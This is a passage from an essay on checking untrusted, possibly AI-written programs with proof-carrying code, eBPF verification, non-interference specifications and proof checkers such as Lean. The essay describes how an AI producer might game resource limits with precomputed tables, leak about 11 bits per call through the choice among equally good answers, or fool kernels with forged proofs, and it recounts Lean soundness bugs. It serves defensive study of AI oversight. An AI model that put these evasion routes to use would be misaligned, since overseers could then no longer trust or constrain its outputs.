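A short argument shows that neither program ever does worse than this. Consider the last job that the greedy rule gives to the busiest machine, and call its length p. When the rule placed it, that machine had the least work, so its load was at most a third of the total length of the other jobs:

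```
finish  ≤  (total − p)/3 + p  =  total/3 + 2p/3  ≤  best + 8/3
```

The last step holds because the best finishing time is at least total/3 and p is at most 4. Finishing times are whole numbers, so the greedy rule's finishing time is at most 2 units above the best, and the local search never makes the greedy rule's answer worse.

A table also passes the time limit. With four possible lengths for each of eight jobs, it has 4⁸ = 65,536 entries. At two bytes each, they take 128 KB, so a limit of 4 KB on code and data excludes this table. But a producer can shrink the table, because the best finishing time doesn't depend on the order of the jobs. The program can sort the jobs by length and store one answer for each sorted list. There are 165 such lists, and their answers take 330 bytes. Sorting the jobs, looking up the answer and matching it to the original order takes about 50 steps.

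The sizes below are rough estimates for eight-byte instructions.

| Program | Steps | Code and data | Worst delay beyond the best finish | 240 steps | 240 steps and 4 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | over 6,561 | under 1 KB | none | fails | fails |
| Full table | about 40 | over 128 KB | none | passes | fails |
| Compact table | about 50 | 1–2 KB | none | passes | passes |
| Local search | 230 | 2–3 KB | 2 units | passes | passes |
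| Greedy rule | 32 | under 1 KB | 2 units | passes | passes |
| Rotation | 8 | under 1 KB | 6 units | passes | passes |

Under the two limits, a producer who knows only the obvious programs loses up to 2 units of time, while one who thinks of the compact table loses nothing. Tighter limits don't help much. A limit of 35 steps would exclude the local search but not the greedy rule, which also picks the best of three machines for each job. A limit of 10 steps would allow little more than the rotation, which can finish at time 12 when 6 is possible.

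### State and non-interference

A module that remembers earlier calls can get around the time limit by spreading a search over them. If it scored 20 assignments per call and kept the best so far, then on repeated calls with the same lengths it would finish the exhaustive search at the 329th. The consumer can prevent this by requiring that earlier calls make no difference:

```
For all earlier histories h and h', and every input x:
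    M's answer to x after h  =  M's answer to x after h'
```

Memory safety ensures that a module carries no data from one call to the next if the module can write only to scratch memory that the consumer clears before each call. Ordinary Lean functions have this property automatically because their results depend only on their arguments. eBPF programs don't automatically have it because they can store data in maps, which the eBPF Foundation says exist from before a program is loaded until after it is unloaded. The local search has the property, but a harmless module that reports the average of all the job lengths it has ever received does not.

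Non-interference has the same form, with secret information in place of history. Suppose the module also receives a list of the customers who ordered the jobs, and the consumer doesn't want it to favour anyone. For job lengths p and customer lists c and c′, the requirement is:

```
For all p, c and c':    M(p, c)  =  M(p, c')
```

This is a relation between two runs. Nobody can detect a violation by watching just one, because any single assignment could have come from a module that ignores the customers. The definition compares only the answers, so it doesn't cover what someone could learn from the running time.

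One way to prove non-interference is to label data. The customer list is secret, anything computed from secret data is secret, and so is anything the program sets in a branch that depends on secret data. The module passes if its answer is never labelled secret. SPARK, the language of the encryption software described earlier, has a similar check, in which programmers list the inputs that may affect each output. Labelling is easy to automate but rejects some programs that satisfy the definition, such as one that checks whether the first customer is a bank and chooses machine 1 either way. A more precise method is to join two copies of the module into one program, give them the same lengths and different customers, and prove that their answers agree. The comparison between two runs then becomes an ordinary postcondition of a single program.

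The exhaustive search passes if it reads only the lengths. A login program can't pass, because its answer must depend on the secret password.

### Full functional correctness

*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* describes functional correctness as usually the most laborious kind of specification, because the proof draws on insights about the code that aren't obvious even to other programmers. For the job module, the consumer could require the best possible answer:

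```
For all lengths p and every assignment a:
    finish(M(p), p)  ≤  finish(a, p)
```

The proof for the exhaustive search needs only the loop invariant that the stored assignment is the best of those tried so far. For the full table, a computer can compare each of the 65,536 entries with all 6,561 assignments, about 430 million comparisons. Larger programs need a more structured proof. Cai and colleagues first wrote their checker as a short functional program in Lean and proved that it accepts only valid proofs. They then proved that a C version, which includes the details of memory management, follows the Lean one.

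This specification accepts the exhaustive search and rejects the harmless greedy rule, which is the opposite of what a consumer worried about optimizers would want. It can also allow more than one assignment for the same jobs. If all eight jobs have length 1, the best finishing time is 3, and 1,680 of the 6,561 possible assignments achieve it. A module that selects among them can send nearly 11 bits per call to anyone who sees the assignments, or consistently put one customer's job on the same machine.

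Alternatively, the consumer can write the greedy rule as the specification and require M(p) = greedy(p) for every p. The module may still run a search, but the search can't affect the answer. This can add as much as 2 units of time, and the consumer has to know in advance which answers are acceptable.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux already restricts eBPF programs enough that it can check them. Before one runs in the kernel, a verifier confirms that it accesses only permitted memory and always ends. The verifier first examines the possible jumps, then follows the paths through the program from the first instruction, tracking what each register can contain, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*. Users without special privileges can submit at most 4,096 instructions, and the verifier examines at most a million as it follows the paths, according to the Linux kernel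 documentation. These limits aren't meant to exclude search. At 30 instructions per assignment, the exhaustive search would take about 197,000 instructions, fewer than the million allowed, although its many branches might prevent the verifier from finishing.

The verifier has accepted more programs as its tracking has improved. Yu (2026), in *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier*, explains that in 2014 the verifier tracked only constants, so it treated a length read from memory as unknown even after the program had checked that it was between 1 and 8. In 2016, the verifier began to track ranges, but it mixed signed and unsigned numbers. In one of Yu's example programs, it concluded that a register held 0 or 1 when the register could hold −8, and would therefore have allowed a write outside the permitted memory. A 2017 version tracked both signed and unsigned ranges and rejected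 the program. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that nobody had comprehensively examined whether the verifier's guarantees are sound, partly because its code changes so much with every release.

The verifier still rejects some safe programs. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. If the first takes u bytes, the program writes the second at position u and allows it at most 800 − u bytes, so the second can't go past the end. The verifier records that u and 800 − u are each between 0 and 800, but not that they add up to 800, so it calculates that the second write could reach byte 1,600.

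*Prove It to the Kernel*, a 2025 paper by Hao Sun and Zhendong Su, lets the user supply a proof at such points. The paper's system, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), works as follows:

1. When the verifier reaches an operation it can't approve, it traces back to the instructions that affect it.
2. It goes through those instructions again and records an exact formula for each value instead of a range.
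3. From the formulas, it builds a condition that would have to be true for the operation to break the rules.
4. A solver outside the kernel proves that the condition can't be true.
5. The kernel checks the proof, corrects its ranges and continues.

For the buffer, the condition is that u is between 0 and 800 and u + (800 − u) is more than 800. The proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, the message that proposed the system to Linux developers, reports proofs from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, the largest of which takes under about 3 seconds to check. The checker has about 5,000 lines, and the kernel doesn't have to trust a solver, which has more than 500,000.

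With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The share might differ for other programs. A developer had found many of the rejections similar. Sun (2025) replied that the 512 programs came from 1,588 compiled files, some of them the same source compiled with different settings. Sun kept only those that led the verifier through different analyses.

Cai and colleagues later found 13 bugs in BCF's checker and showed that forged proofs could make the kernel accept unsafe programs. Their own checker rejected the forgeries and ran 1.3 times as fast.

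BCF requires proofs only where the existing analysis fails. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, Fink (2026) proposes a certificate for the whole program that includes the loop invariants, so the kernel doesn't have to search for them. An early prototype handles a subset of eBPF programs. Fink considers the safety policy a central design problem because it has to cover every kernel function and resource a program can use, and has to be updated as the kernel changes.

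Programs that the eBPF verifier rejects can be hard to repair, even for AI. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections. The abstract in eBPF'26's *Schedule* (2026) reports that 47% of them returned only a generic error code. Language models given the verifier's log completed 0–37% of 75 benchmark repair tasks on the first attempt. Showing them where in the program a fact needed for verification was lost raised their success rate by 11 to 21 percentage points.

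Most of the difficulty comes from a few operations. Huang and Payer (2025) found that only 1.62–3.74% of the memory operations in public eBPF programs couldn't be proved safe. A producer can often add a run-time test before such an operation, as in Necula and Lee's scheme.

### Limits on effects and limits on computation

Memory safety, a fixed interface, non-interference and functional correctness limit what a program can affect. The ban on new code and the bounds on time, memory and size limit how it computes. A ban on stored state does some of both, because it stops a program from influencing its own later answers and from resuming an earlier search.

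Limits on effects more directly address the original worry, that a program might take a harmful route nobody had forbidden. A module that can't open a network connection can't do harm through one, whether its code would have reached that action by search, from a table or by accident. The consumer also doesn't need to define what counts as an optimizer. But these limits cover only the effects the consumer has described, and every useful program must be allowed some effect. For example, the job module's answers determine which machines are busy, however limited its memory access is.

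Limits on computation address the worry less directly, by restricting how much a program can search while it runs. Within 240 steps, the module can't score more than 240 assignments. The limit doesn't restrict searches the producer ran beforehand, whose results are stored in the compact table. It is more informative when the producer can't prepare an answer for every input. With 60 jobs and lengths from 1 to 100, a full table would need 10¹²⁰ entries. Even then, a producer could train a neural network on the results of earlier searches, and the network might choose well without searching, as AlphaGo's policy network does.

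A limit on computation becomes less informative when it is a requirement. Among job modules that people would normally write, a short, fast one is probably a simple rule with mediocre answers. An AI that has to meet the limits and is also rewarded for early finishing times will look for the exceptions, such as the compact table, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The consumer has selected for programs that are short, fast and very good, and most of the easy ways to produce one involve a search somewhere else.

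A proof of memory safety is less affected by this pressure. A module with a valid proof writes only where the policy allows, however hard the producer searched. The inference that a confined module is harmless can weaken, though, because a producer aiming for some further effect has to achieve it through the permitted answers, for example by choosing among the 1,680 equally good assignments. The consumer can remove that choice by specifying which assignment to return in a tie.

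For most purposes, then, the consumer should first limit the program's effects, and then limit its computation to control resource use and restrict what it can work out at run time. The owner of the warehouse program, for example, could allow the search but cap the size of each order, restrict the list of suppliers and require a person to approve anything else.

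## What a valid proof leaves open

Even a specification as strict as "return the best possible assignment" allowed the job module 1,680 equally good answers for eight jobs of length 1. Such gaps can remain even when the checker is sound and the theorem is the one the consumer intended. The program may still surprise the consumer in anything the theorem doesn't cover, including unspecified outputs, the physical behaviour of the computer, and what happens when other programs or people use the answers.

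### Many programs for one specification

Suppose a shop wants a program that works out the postage for a parcel:

```
For every weight w from 1 to 1,000 grams:
    postage(w) = 2    if w ≤ 100
    postage(w) = 5    otherwise
```

The program receives the weight as a 16-bit number from 0 to 65,535. The specification fixes the output for 1,000 of these inputs and allows any output for the other 64,536. For a weight of 1,001 grams, one program may report an error, another may charge 5 and another may charge nothing, and all of them have valid proofs. The difference matters only if the program receives such a weight, which could happen if a scale is faulty.

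A specification that fixes every output can still be met by more than one program. The three programs in an earlier section doubled a number by search, by table lookup and by addition, and all gave the same answers.

Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, calls this "program proof aliasing". Two programs Π and Π′ are aliases if one satisfies the safety predicate exactly when the other does, given the same invariants and postcondition:

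```
SP(Π, Inv, Post)   ⇔   SP(Π′, Inv, Post)
```

Read literally, this makes any two safe programs aliases. The case is more informative when the same proof certifies both programs, as it does for Necula and Lee's seven-line program and the altered version that adds two instead of one.

Necula and Lee promised only that proof-carrying code would obey the safety policy. Vanegue thinks many people wrongly believe that it also protects a program's integrity, meaning that the program does what its specification requires and nothing else. A program can do unintended computations that its proof doesn't cover, which Vanegue calls "weird machines", a term from computer security.

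In one place he overstates this freedom, writing that any program passes as long as the right values appear at the points where the proof checks them. Necula's verification condition also covers every memory access between those points, so the extra computation can't break the memory policy. But a policy that concerns only memory still permits a wide range of extra computation.

### The cost of ruling out extra computation

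In Vanegue's ideal version of proof-carrying code, exactly one program satisfies each safety proof. A slightly weaker version ignores differences in register names. Either would require a specification that describes the program almost line by line, because even if the shop fixed all 65,536 postage charges, a programmer could add an instruction that does nothing and get a second program.

A consumer who can write that specification already has the program and doesn't need an AI to supply it. The producer would also lose the freedom to choose a program with an easy proof, which was decisive in the P³ experiments. Vanegue accepts that a realistic system should allow a class of programs that agree on the properties of interest.

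His other suggestion is to use a logic that tracks resources. In ordinary logic, a proof can use an assumption many times or not at all, whereas in linear logic it must use each assumption exactly once. From "I have a coin" and "a coin buys a cup of tea", one can derive a cup of tea, but not two cups, and not a cup with the coin left over. A similar rule for programs would forbid them to compute a result and then ignore it or use it more than once.

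This rule would reject the seven-line program because it uses the address in r1 twice, to find the tag and to write the data word, and discards the incremented value if the tag is zero. Vanegue points out that some algorithms save time by storing results for reuse. The rule also wouldn't distinguish the version that adds one from the one that adds two, because both use the same registers the same number of times. It would limit how much spare computation a program can do, but not what it computes. When Vanegue wrote, nobody had a complete theory or implementation of proof-carrying code based on linear logic.

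He recommends combining proofs with cryptographic signatures in the meantime. But a signature doesn't help a consumer who distrusts the producer, which might be the case with an AI. That consumer would do better to specify more of the program's outputs. For the postage program, one extra line in the specification could require an error for every weight outside the permitted range.

### What the machine model leaves out

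A proof can establish exactly what a program outputs without establishing everything an observer can measure about it. The proof covers only what its model of the machine describes, and Necula and Lee's model leaves out timing, among other things.

A login routine might compare a guess with the stored password one character at a time and stop at the first mismatch. It accepts the right password and rejects all others, so it satisfies a specification that covers only its answers. But it takes longer to reject a guess whose first three characters are correct than one whose first character is wrong, so someone who measures the time learns something about the password. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* adds that a computer's electrical and magnetic emissions can reveal secrets. Engineers call such leaks side channels.

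The consumer can put time into the specification, which extends non-interference from the answer to the number of steps. For passwords and guesses of equal length:

```
For every guess g, and all passwords s and s' that differ from g:
    steps(g, s)  =  steps(g, s')
```

A routine that always compares every character meets this requirement. However, one step can take longer than another, for example when the processor doesn't have the data in its cache. A proof about steps therefore covers real time only if the model also describes the cache. Such models are possible, since the essay's author has helped prove the absence of timing leaks for some hardware and compilers. Proofs about power use and emissions need further models.

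Hardware can also fail to do what the model describes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. The paper doesn't name the systems, but it cites Onur Mutlu and Jeremie Kim's survey of Rowhammer, a weakness in some memory chips. Accessing one row of cells very often in these chips can disturb neighbouring rows and change bits there.

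In 2015, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google used Rowhammer to escape from Native Client, a sandbox that checked machine code before running it. The code was safe when it passed the check, but Rowhammer then flipped bits in it, turning it into different code. This can't happen in Necula and Lee's abstract machine, where a memory word changes only when an instruction writes to it. A proof that a program never overwrites its own code would remain valid for the abstract machine even if the code on the real machine changed.

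Foundational proof-carrying code has the same limitation. Vanegue considers it more resistant to unintended computation because its rules also state what each instruction leaves unchanged. He notes, however, that attacks remain possible where its model of memory or the processor is incomplete. A proof can also leave out software that the program runs on, as happened with the Lean runtime that lean-zip used.

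### Two proved parts that plan together

A proof about one program also doesn't cover what happens when somebody connects it to another. The two routines below are for an electric heater with settings from 0 to 4:

```
predict(t, h):         return t + 2h − 3

closest(f, target):    best := 0
                       for h = 1 to 4:
                           if |f(h) − target| < |f(best) − target|
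                               then best := h
                       return best
```

The first routine takes a room's present temperature t and the heater setting h, and predicts the temperature an hour later. It doesn't choose a setting. Its producer proves that it always returns t + 2h − 3 and has no other effect.

The second routine takes any function f and returns the number from 0 to 4 whose value under f is closest to a target. Its producer proves that it does this for every f. The routine compares options but makes no predictions. If f gave the prices of five sandwiches, the routine would return the number of the sandwich whose price is closest to a given budget.

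A third line connects them:

```
control(t):    return closest(h ↦ predict(t, h), 20)
```

At 15 degrees, the five predictions are 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, so the program chooses setting 4. At 21 degrees, they are 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26, so it chooses setting 1. The combined program selects actions by their predicted results, though neither routine does so alone. If someone changes the target from 20 to 30, the program will heat a 25-degree room at full power. Both proofs will still be valid because neither concerns the target.

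*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes an AI design with code around a predictor, so a proof about the predictor alone would not cover that code.

To prove something about the whole system, a producer needs a contract for each part, stating what the part assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The producer must also show that each part's assumptions follow from the guarantees of the parts that feed it, and that the contracts together imply a specification for the whole. For the heater, the specification could be that if a room starts between 15 and 23 degrees, it is still in that range at the end of every hour.

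The five predictions run from t − 3 to t + 5 in steps of 2. If t is between 15 and 23, then 20 lies within that range, and the closest prediction is at most 1 degree away from it. The program therefore picks a setting whose predicted result is between 19 and 21. To get from the prediction to the room, the proof needs a contract for the room as well:

```
|actual temperature − predicted temperature|  ≤  2
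```

The actual temperature after an hour is then between 17 and 23. This is inside the starting range, so by induction the same argument works for every later hour. This conclusion about a physical room rests on an assumption that nobody can prove from the code.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend dividing a proof about an AI system into obligations for its components. They acknowledge that some components have no formal specification. A neural network trained to predict temperatures, for example, has no simple formula like t + 2h − 3. They point to techniques that divide a system automatically and infer the contracts between its parts.

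So far, proofs about widely used software mostly cover only parts of it. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes a four-week project in which an AI framework, AlphaProof Code, helped prove several cryptographic guarantees of the Signal protocol. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified. When they tried older versions, the system identified flaws that Signal had already fixed. The project didn't cover the whole app, so there is still no proof that the app always uses the protocol as those guarantees require.

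### Effects through people and other systems

The heater program's output has one simple use, but a program that writes text or plans has most of its effects through whoever reads them. A proof that a boiler repair plan has at most ten steps and mentions only approved tools doesn't establish what happens to the boiler when someone follows the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications that relate inputs to outputs from those that relate inputs to outcomes. Verifying the second kind requires a model of the world.

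The same problem arises when the reader is another program. Suppose an AI-written program sends only valid requests to another company's database, but one sequence of them triggers an undiscovered bug. A proof that rules this out would need an exact description of the database and of every other system the requests might affect.

People are harder to describe than databases, but a proof doesn't always have to predict what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them. In the heater example, suppose the prediction is exact except that someone may open a window, which cools the room by up to 2 degrees an hour. The proof already covers every pattern of opening and closing the window, but not someone bringing in another heater that warms the room by an extra 5 degrees.

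Choosing a suitable set of behaviours is much harder for text. If the model allows readers to respond in any way, no text is provably safe, because some imaginable reader would respond to it by doing harm. If the model excludes some responses, the proof doesn't apply to readers who respond in those ways.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of proving that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation. The user might post the answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer can't know whose minds the proof would have to model. It is also unclear what to prove, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

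### The case for proofs about the world

Dickson was responding to two proposals to extend formal proof to the physical world. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes proof-carrying code the core of a plan for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. People would decide on the specifications, with help from AI. The AI could write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker. Computer chips would run only code with a valid proof, and machines such as drones and DNA synthesizers would check each action against a formal rule before carrying it out. Tegmark and Omohundro don't want to rely on small groups of people to enforce these rules, because an AGI might persuade, bribe or blackmail those people.

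Their central premise is that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that takes only 300 lines of Python. They also expect AI to find proofs too complex for people, and results from 2025 and 2026 partly support this forecast.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the deployed programs to be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Instead, other AI tools would work out what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI*, a recorded talk, describes an example in which an automated tool converted a network that added numbers into Python code. A proof in Dafny then established that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. They argue that this conversion needn't make AI slower, because networks have an advantage in learning an algorithm but not in running it afterwards.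 The talk calls the addition example a toy, and it is weak evidence about larger networks.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AGI may find.

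This works for a finite computer that the axioms describe completely. It is less convincing for the physical world, where a missing proof means only that the axioms allow some situation that violates the property, and that situation might never occur. For example, the heater program has no safety proof without the assumption about prediction errors, but the room may stay comfortable anyway.

Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and colleagues emphasize such assumptions more. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has a safety specification, a model of how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification relative to that model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

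They give a simple rule for allowing for errors in the model. Suppose someone has proved that a system is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then:

```
P(the system is safe for n steps in reality)   ≥   (1 − ε)^n
```

If the heater program makes a decision every hour, a year has 8,760 steps. An error probability ε of one in 10,000 guarantees only a 42% chance of a year without a violation, whereas one in a million guarantees 99.1%. The formula starts from the proof, but ε has to come from evidence about the real room. Past measurements may underestimate ε if an adversary looks for conditions in which the model fails.

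### Dickson's objection

Dickson accepts that formal verification is useful for software but doubts that anyone can build the models these proposals need. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to establish that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would have left about 80% of the risk.

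Dickson argues that the threats that most concern AI safety researchers are much harder to model than a landing. He thinks predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need accurate data about the body's initial state. A Google project took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

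He doesn't expect AI to remove these obstacles in time. AI can help find proofs, but he sees little evidence that it will soon supply the missing models and measurements. Nearly all the AI-written proofs of 2025 and 2026 concern mathematics or software, so they don't refute this.

Dickson's last objection would apply even with a perfect model. Someone who receives a DNA synthesizer and a proof about its design can check the proof, but still has to establish that this machine matches the design, with no manufacturing defects or hidden changes. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys, but they say that proving it would detect every physically possible attack is still an unsolved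 problem.

### Replies and remaining disagreements

A commenter on Dickson's post objects that Dickson attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one the post cites. In the cited paper, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. The commenter is right about that example, since it requires comparing sequences with known ones but not simulating a human body. But the paper also proposes an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that its risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, and Dickson's objection applies to that proposal.

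Dickson also writes as if the proposals required a failure rate of zero, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a proven limit on the probability of failure. They point out that engineers already prove, for example, that robots will avoid collisions, relative to a model of the robot and its surroundings. The heater proof is of this kind. Dickson would presumably answer that these guarantees are only as good as their models, and Dalrymple and colleagues don't dispute that.

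Nor does every proof about a physical system need a detailed simulation. A weight of mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k has a total energy E that never changes, where v is its speed and x its distance from rest:

```
E  =  ½·m·v²  +  ½·k·x²        so at all times   |x|  ≤  √(2E / k)
```

The limit on x holds forever, and nobody has to calculate the weight's path. Friction only reduces the energy, so the limit also holds for a real spring, as long as nobody pushes the weight and the spring doesn't break. Engineers can choose designs that have simple limits like this. Nobody knows of a comparable law for how people respond to a message.

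Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans that threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. However, an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every harmful plan. The AI's own model of the world might also be as hard to interpret as the AI itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is useful because other people can then challenge them, but it doesn't make them true. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want each system to monitor whether its model still fits the world and to hand control to a trusted backup if it doesn't. The heater program could switch to a simple thermostat after any prediction error of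 more than 2 degrees. A backup helps only if it can act before the harm occurs.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate in ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They concede that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on the state of human cells. That concession supports Dickson's point about initial data more than Goertzel's about new theories.

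*Formal Verification is Overrated*, another recorded talk, agrees with Dickson about biology and compares the knowledge required to a thousand years of progress. It supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this can't replace work on the safety of AI itself, partly because developers who gave up generally capable AI for verified tools would fall behind their competitors.

Both sides can accept the heater proof and still disagree about how many dangerous situations resemble the heater. Preventing people from logging in to a computer without the right credentials probably does, because the computer's designers decide how it works and can describe most of it exactly, but running a chatbot that talks to millions of people does not. Neither proposal contains a model that would change this.

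### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a planned platform for maintaining formal world models and specifications and for checking proofs. In April 2025, nine teams were to develop quantitative safety guarantees for areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project aimed to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Its leaders said the industry was reluctant to adopt the AI method they wanted to use because it lacked safety guarantees.

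In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that its Safeguarded AI programme had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for producing guaranteed systems because ARIA expected general-purpose models to provide many of the same capabilities soon. ARIA put more effort into the mathematical tools instead. In 2026, ARIA announced that the applications would focus mainly on cybersecurity rather than physical systems, and Dalrymple became the programme's technical advisor. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit for formal verification by large groups of AI agents. It still mentions power grids, supply chains and clinical trials as possible uses.

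ARIA attributes these changes to the rapid progress of AI, not to a failure to model the physical world, so they don't show that Dickson was right. But they move the work to an area where his objections carry less weight. A proof about software can use the program's actual code, whereas a proof about a power grid needs a model of the weather and of when people charge their cars.

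## When a passed check does not prove the intended theorem

A proof about a program's actual code still depends on the software that checks it and on the person who reads the theorem. The checker may have a bug that makes it accept a false statement. The proof may use an axiom that nobody has justified. Or the proof may be sound but establish something other than what the reader had in mind. In the summer of 2026, Lean's developers fixed several bugs in its checker, many of which AI models helped find.

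### A disproof that passed two checkers

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, a co-author of a verified proof checker called Candle, published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has proved or refuted it. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' explanation of why Lean accepted the file.

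The fault was in Lean's kernel, the part that makes the final check. Lean users can define new types of data, such as a tree that stores its branches in a list. To check such a definition, the kernel first builds a simpler helper type. If none of the definition's parts used a parameter, the kernel left that parameter out of the helper type and never checked it. Kumar's file put an invalid expression in such a parameter and used it to prove False, a statement that no sound system can prove. Every statement follows from False, so the same trick could have "proved" the conjecture.

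Ordinary Lean source doesn't trigger the bug, because another part of Lean checks the expression first. The file bypassed that check by sending the definition directly to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

The file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug in the old version made it accept the expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and the newest version no longer had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

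### More bugs in the kernel

A few days earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.1. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.0 list five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.1 describe three more that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI later found with the company's internal models.

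One of Selsam's three bugs was a subtle error in how the kernel stored the results of equality checks. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never wrongly reports that they are equal, but it sometimes fails to detect that they are. It may therefore detect that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored its past results by putting equal expressions into one group. After the first two checks, A, B and C were all in the same group, so the kernel treated A and C as equal, although it would not have done so if it had checked that pair first. A carefully built input used this dependence on order to make the kernel construct an inconsistent definition, which led to a proof of False. The fix was to store a result only for the exact pair compared.

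The table compares Lean's official kernel with nanoda and with lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself.

| Bug | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (Kumar) | Affected | Not affected, but an old version had a different bug | Affected |
| Stored equality answers (Selsam) | Affected | Not affected | Not reported |
| Faulty test for whether an expression is a statement (Selsam) | Affected | Affected | Probably not affected |
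| Overflowing memory counter (Selsam) | Affected | Not affected | Not reported |

As far as Lean's developers know, each bug was absent from at least one checker. Triggering any of these bugs requires a deliberately constructed input, so they matter little to a mathematician who writes and checks her own proofs. But a consumer who receives proofs from an untrusted AI can't rule out such an input.

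### Making a checker harder to fool

Lean's design follows a 1970s idea that *50 years of proof assistants* traces to Edinburgh LCF, a proof system in which only the rules of inference could create an object of the type "theorem". A bug in a proof-finding program, however complex, could stop it from finding a proof but couldn't produce a false theorem, so only the kernel, which implements the rules of inference, has to be correct.

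But even a small kernel still depends on other software. The memory-counter bug was in the code that runs every Lean program. To exploit it, an attacker had to push a 32-bit counter past its maximum, which required a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The kernel also uses a library called GMP for arithmetic on large numbers, and older versions of GMP have bugs that can cause unsound results in Lean.

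Independent checkers help with both problems because they can use different code and different libraries. The Lean project maintains a public site where anyone can submit a kernel, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that neither would catch alone. The benefit depends on how independent the checkers are. In July, Lean4lean had the same flaw as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part from the official code. Programmers working separately can also make the same mistake. Since one file can exploit unrelated bugs in two checkers, it is not safe to estimate the risk of an attack by multiplying their failure rates.

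A third defence is to prove the checker correct. Candle has such a proof, although it checks a simpler logic than Lean's. Lean4lean's proof is still in progress, and nested types like the tree above are among the last parts left to formalise. A verified checker still depends on whatever checked its own proof, and on the assumption that its logic is sound. Even so, anyone proving the checker correct would have had to justify the step that let the unchecked parameter through.

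Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs from an untrusted source. The Lean manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. The consumer first writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the producer's proof in a sandbox, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code during compilation. It exports the proof as plain data, checks that data outside the sandbox with Lean's kernel, the nanoda checker, or both, and confirms that the proved statement matches the consumer's.

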